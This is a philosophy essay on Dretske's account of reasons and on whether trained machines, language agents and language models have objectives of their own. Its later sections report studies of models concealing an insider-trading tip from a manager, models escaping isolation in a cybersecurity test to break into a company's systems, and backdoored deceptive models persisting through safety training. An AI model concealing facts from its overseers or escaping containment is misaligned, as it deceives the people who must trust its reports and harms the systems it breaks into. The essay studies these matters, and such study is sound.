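Dretske accepted that only local properties can set a movement off, but he argued that content explains why the state leads to that movement and not another. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he used the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, turning up the volume.

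*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) describes how Dretske applied this to reasons. In an invented example that illustrates the steps, a rat can get food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on.

1. The rat has an inner state, C, which occurs only when the light is on. Dretske would say that C indicates the light. This is a matter of reliable connection and requires no understanding.
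2. The rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives.
3. The food strengthens a link between C and the pressing movement, M. Had C occurred at random, pressing whenever C occurred would seldom have paid off, and no strong link would have formed.
4. Because C gained control of M by indicating the light, it now has the function of indicating the light. A state with a function can fail to carry it out. If a reflection sets C off while the light is out, C misrepresents, and this is what makes it a belief and not merely a sign.
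5. The next time the light comes on, C occurs and triggers M through ordinary nerve signals.

Dretske identified a basic desire for food with the tendency to form such links when a movement results in food. He also had an unusual view of behaviour. When Lilian raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, her behaviour is the whole process in which her belief and desire make her hand rise, not the rising itself. What the belief indicated while she was learning helps to explain why this process exists, and so helps to explain her behaviour.

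The vending machine fits this pattern. Its makers built it to respond to a certain size and weight because objects of that size and weight are nearly always real quarters. Whether Gus's coin is genuine has no effect inside the machine today, but the machine works as it does partly because most such coins have been genuine.

On this account, the contact model describes the triggering cause reasonably well. C happens just before the movement, and an unbroken series of steps connects it to the muscles. The structuring cause may come years before the movement, and it acts now only through the links it left in the brain.

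### Too late, or too long ago

Many of Dretske's critics complained that he had explained the wrong thing. By the time Lilian raises her hand in class, the links in her brain are already in place. If the content of her belief mattered only while they were forming, it explains something about her childhood, but we ordinarily think her belief is doing something now. Dretske could answer that raising her hand is the whole process, and that we do explain processes by how they came to be set up. Someone who asks why a car slows down when the driver presses the left-hand pedal wants to hear how engineers connect the brakes, not about the driver's foot. But a teacher who asks Lilian why she raised her hand isn't asking how the links in her brain were formed.

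Content may not matter even during learning. The light affects the rat's brain only through signals from its eyes, and a chemical change near C strengthens the link when food arrives. So the argument from local properties seems to apply to learning too. Dretske can reply that the link wouldn't have formed if C hadn't indicated the light, but then he is assuming that dependence is enough for causation. Someone who thinks causation requires production will find only chains of local events, both when the rat learns and when it later acts.

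Ludwig's main objection is that C has no content until it already causes M, because having content consists in having gained control of M in a certain way. So C's content can't explain how it gained control, just as being champion can't explain why a runner won the final that made her champion. C gained control because it indicated the light, which it did before it represented anything. One reply is that when we mention a belief's content, we point to this earlier fact. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we don't just mention the earlier fact itself. His objection seems right, but it leaves Dretske with a weaker claim that still matters, since the earlier fact is about how C was related to the rat's surroundings, not about C's local properties.

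Ludwig also objected that a belief doesn't lead to any particular movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot to embarrass you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske could reply that learning recruits the state to play a flexible role alongside others, but Ludwig doubted that simple rewards could build such a role. The Sokoban agent is some evidence that they can, since it learned through trial and error to form internal plans that lead to different pushes on different boards, though a puzzle with four directions to move in is far simpler than deciding how to respond to an insult.

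### A person five minutes old

If reasons depend on a history of learning, then something without such a history has no reasons. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and that, by chance, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to recognise his friends. On Dretske's account, the copy hasn't learned anything, so its states have no content and it does nothing for a reason. Ludwig uses a simpler case. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by what he wanted and believed. Ludwig thinks this alone shows that such explanations aren't about a distant past.

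The example is persuasive about what people mean when they give reasons, since they rarely have anyone's learning history in mind, but it is less persuasive about what reasons are. People would also go on spending a perfect counterfeit note until someone told them where it came from, and they would have been wrong to think it was money. A supporter of Dretske can add that the copy would soon start to have reasons, because it would learn from the results of its actions. But in its first minute the copy's arm would reach for a cup exactly as Davidson's would, and an onlooker would predict this equally well by supposing that it wanted coffee. If the copy has no reasons in that first minute, having them would make no difference to what it does in that time.

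*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects a different part of the account, the comparison between people and thermostats. Dretske compared a thermostat turning on the furnace because the room got cold to a duke standing up because the queen came in. The article replies that the English word "because" hides a difference that Dutch speakers mark with separate words, "oorzaak" for a cause and "reden" for a reason. The duke does differ from a thermostat in that he can consider what to do, but the existence of two words doesn't show that a reason can't also be a cause.

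### Machines that people wire and machines that learn

The thermostat shows why Dretske doubted that a machine acts for its own reasons when it only follows its programmers' instructions. The person who installs a thermostat connects it to the heater because she knows that its inner state depends on the temperature of the room. What the state indicates helps explain the wiring only because she has a belief about it, so the reasons are hers. The same is true of the makers of the vending machine and the engineers who decided how a delivery robot should store the information that a bridge is closed.

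Training, not a person, sets the connections between a neural network's internal states. In supervised learning, training adjusts the connections to bring each output closer to a correct answer that engineers supply. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, and training adjusts the connections to make rewarded actions more likely. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But he thinks those criteria are too easy to meet and that only the reinforcement learning systems are agents.

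Butlin's reason is that reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. When the Sokoban agent pushes a box, it changes the board it faces next, and the training rewards pushes that make later ones possible. A network that labels photographs doesn't affect its inputs, since the next photograph is the same whatever label the network gave the last one. So the Sokoban agent learns to use the effects of its actions over a whole game, which is much closer to acting for the sake of something.

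The purpose can belong to the learner even though engineers choose the reward. A psychologist chooses what the rat gets for pressing the bar, but this doesn't make the rat's hunger hers. Choosing what a learner is rewarded for is different from deciding which of its inner states will control which movement. It is harder to say where language models belong. While they learn to predict text that people have already written, they resemble the network that labels photographs. But companies commonly train them further with rewards, such as for solving a problem, and then each piece of text the model writes affects what it works with next. If Butlin is right, this later training is the more likely source of any reasons of their own.

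### Desires written in English

Other philosophers think that some systems built on language models have beliefs and desires however they were trained. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue this for "language agents", programs that give a language model files in which to record observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a description in plain English and a growing list of memories. The program selects the memories that seem relevant, gives them to the model, and prompts it to plan the character's day. One character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and included their answers in its plans.

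Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such a character believes something when its memory contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something when its memory contains one that describes it as a goal. They then go through the main theories of belief and desire.

- Dispositionalists say that to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character was disposed to do what would lead to a party.
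- Interpretationists, including Davidson, say that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. Without the goal of a party, its long series of conversations has little to connect them.
- Representationalists say that beliefs and desires are inner representations with the right causal powers. The sentences in the character's memory are true or false, and they affect what it does.

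They admit that some theories, such as those that require conscious experience or a humanlike inner organisation, give a different answer. They also leave out standalone language models, because it isn't clear that these have stable enough desires.

This argument assumes that the stored sentences shape the behaviour, as List assumes for beliefs and desires when he defines causal control. A researcher can easily test this by deleting the sentence about the party, running the program again and seeing whether the invitations stop. But even if they stop, that wouldn't settle whether the meaning of the sentence matters. Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use, requires that a belief have both a content and causal powers, and the soprano's note has both. We would also have to explain why these words in a file lead to invitations. Part of the explanation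 is that programmers arranged for goals to go into the prompt, much as an installer connects a thermostat. Another part is that the model learned from text in which people had used the word "party" to talk about parties, so a fact about what the word means helped to shape the network.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that a system has mental states of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. This condition rules out a marionette, even one whose behaviour is as complicated as a person's, since a puppeteer's thoughts about each movement cause it. The party planner seems to pass, because no programmer had any thoughts about whom it would invite first. Dretske's objection to the thermostat is similar, but it concerns the thoughts behind the wiring rather than those behind each movement. On his view, a marionette programmed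 in advance and left to run would still act for its programmer's reasons.

### Two coins and an insider tip

Whether a goal belongs to a system or to the people who set it up matters most when the system deceives someone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, begins with a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether the machine's output says it will trade on inside information, and the second whether the output says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the output says that the machine will make the trade and won't admit it. Nothing in the machine selected that output because it would mislead someone, even though it looks like a plan to deceive.

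His experiments, published in September 2026, used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He changed the prompts and measured the probabilities that each model gave to its possible answers. He did not patch or otherwise edit activations, so the results can show which features of the prompt affect an answer, but not which internal states carry the effect.

In one experiment, the prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the model was later asked which one it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. Every run had the same text up to that question, so the network was in the same state each time, and no particular choice could have existed in only some of the runs. But when the prompt stated a secret choice, the model gave about 99.9% of its probability to that choice. So a model can keep a secret that is in its context, but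 its later report of a secret choice doesn't show that it had made one.

Shkolnikov also distinguished the answer a model considers more probable from the answer it writes, which can differ because the choice of each word is usually partly random. He showed the models an equipment log and asked questions whose true answers were clear from it. Where the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false. Some answers were false even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability, and it would be wrong to call these lies, because they resulted from chance.

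### What changed the chance of concealment

For the main experiments, he rebuilt a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had designed in 2023. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader. A colleague called Sally tells Alpha about a merger before it is public, and Alpha buys shares. Amy, the manager, then asks a question such as whether non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as

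q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T)),

where P(D) is the probability of the deceptive answer and P(T) that of the truthful one. If a model gives 0.3 to the deceptive answer and 0.6 to the truthful one, q is one third.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on q in Gemma (percentage points) | Effect on q in Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't already know about the tip | +33 | +13 |
| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment protects the gains | +12 | +9 |
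| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 |
| The prompt adds a strategy of concealment to an objective and a motive | +48 | +24 |

The effect of what Amy knows is the best evidence of something like deception. Concealing the tip can mislead her only if she doesn't already know about it, and the models were more inclined to conceal it when she didn't, even with nothing at stake for the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that whether a report can mislead its reader causally affects the models' preference. One reason for caution is that the effect depended on which answer concealed the tip. In Gemma it was 59 points when "No" did and only 8 when "Yes" did, and in Qwen it fell from 25 points to 1. Another is that the prompt described Amy as someone who "knows the merger was communicated to you before it was public". Those words repeat the true answer,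 which might make the models more likely to give it regardless of what they register about Amy. A follow-up that described her knowledge in other ways was inconclusive.

The results for Alpha's objective are stranger. Telling the model to maximise returns made it slightly more likely to conceal the tip when concealment cost money. If it were pursuing higher returns, the instruction should have made concealment less likely. Perhaps profit-seeking traders tend to hide things in the text that the models learned from. But in these conditions the models often failed comprehension questions about what the report would cost, so they may have been following the objective while misunderstanding the rules. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

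In the last experiment, he gave the models an objective of protecting the gains and a motive for hiding the source. A second prompt also told them to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this strategy made a large difference, even when the models reasoned before they answered. He didn't register this experiment in advance, and he points out that it doesn't rule out that models can work out a deceptive strategy for themselves.

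### Whether the objective is the model's own

Shkolnikov takes an agent to be a system whose behaviour comes from its own objective, and he compares this with Davidson's distinction between a reason someone has and the reason for which she acts. He argues that none of his experiments shows that a deceptive objective was the model's own. In each, the objective or strategy came from the prompt or could have come from the training data, and these sources are enough to explain what the model did. He says the same about a July 2026 incident in which models in a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The task supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept running the models until they reached a stopping point. He regards the incident as strong evidence of what the models can do and how hard they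 are to control, but not of malicious agency.

His argument is convincing about prompts. Someone who reads out a misleading script because her employer told her to is not the source of the deception, and a model that plays Alpha may be in a similar position. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this and still say that the whole system, with Alpha's goal in its instructions, has that goal, just as the party planner has its own. The model and the system it runs in would then have different objectives. Shkolnikov also distinguishes the model's agency from the system's.

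Shkolnikov and Dretske disagree much more about training. Shkolnikov holds that if an objective may have come from training, nobody has shown that it is the model's own, whereas Dretske holds that a system gets its own reasons through learning. If training always counted against a machine's objectives being its own, upbringing ought to count against a person's. Shkolnikov answers that even a bacterium has an inner state that its environment doesn't fully determine, and he suggests that a machine may have to learn by interacting with the physical world before it could have an objective of its own. Yet the Sokoban agent's moves partly determined what it learned from, even though it acted only in a simulated grid.

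This disagreement affects which experiments could settle the matter. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively when a certain cue appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Shkolnikov accepts this as evidence that such behaviour can persist, but not that it originated in the models, because the researchers put it there. By that standard, the more control an experimenter has over where an objective comes from, the less the experiment can show that the objective belongs to the model. On Dretske's account, it doesn't matter who arranged the training, just as the rat's reasons don't depend on who put the food behind the bar. Researchers would have to find out whether some state in the model came to control its answers because it indicated, for example, that the manager didn't know about the tip.
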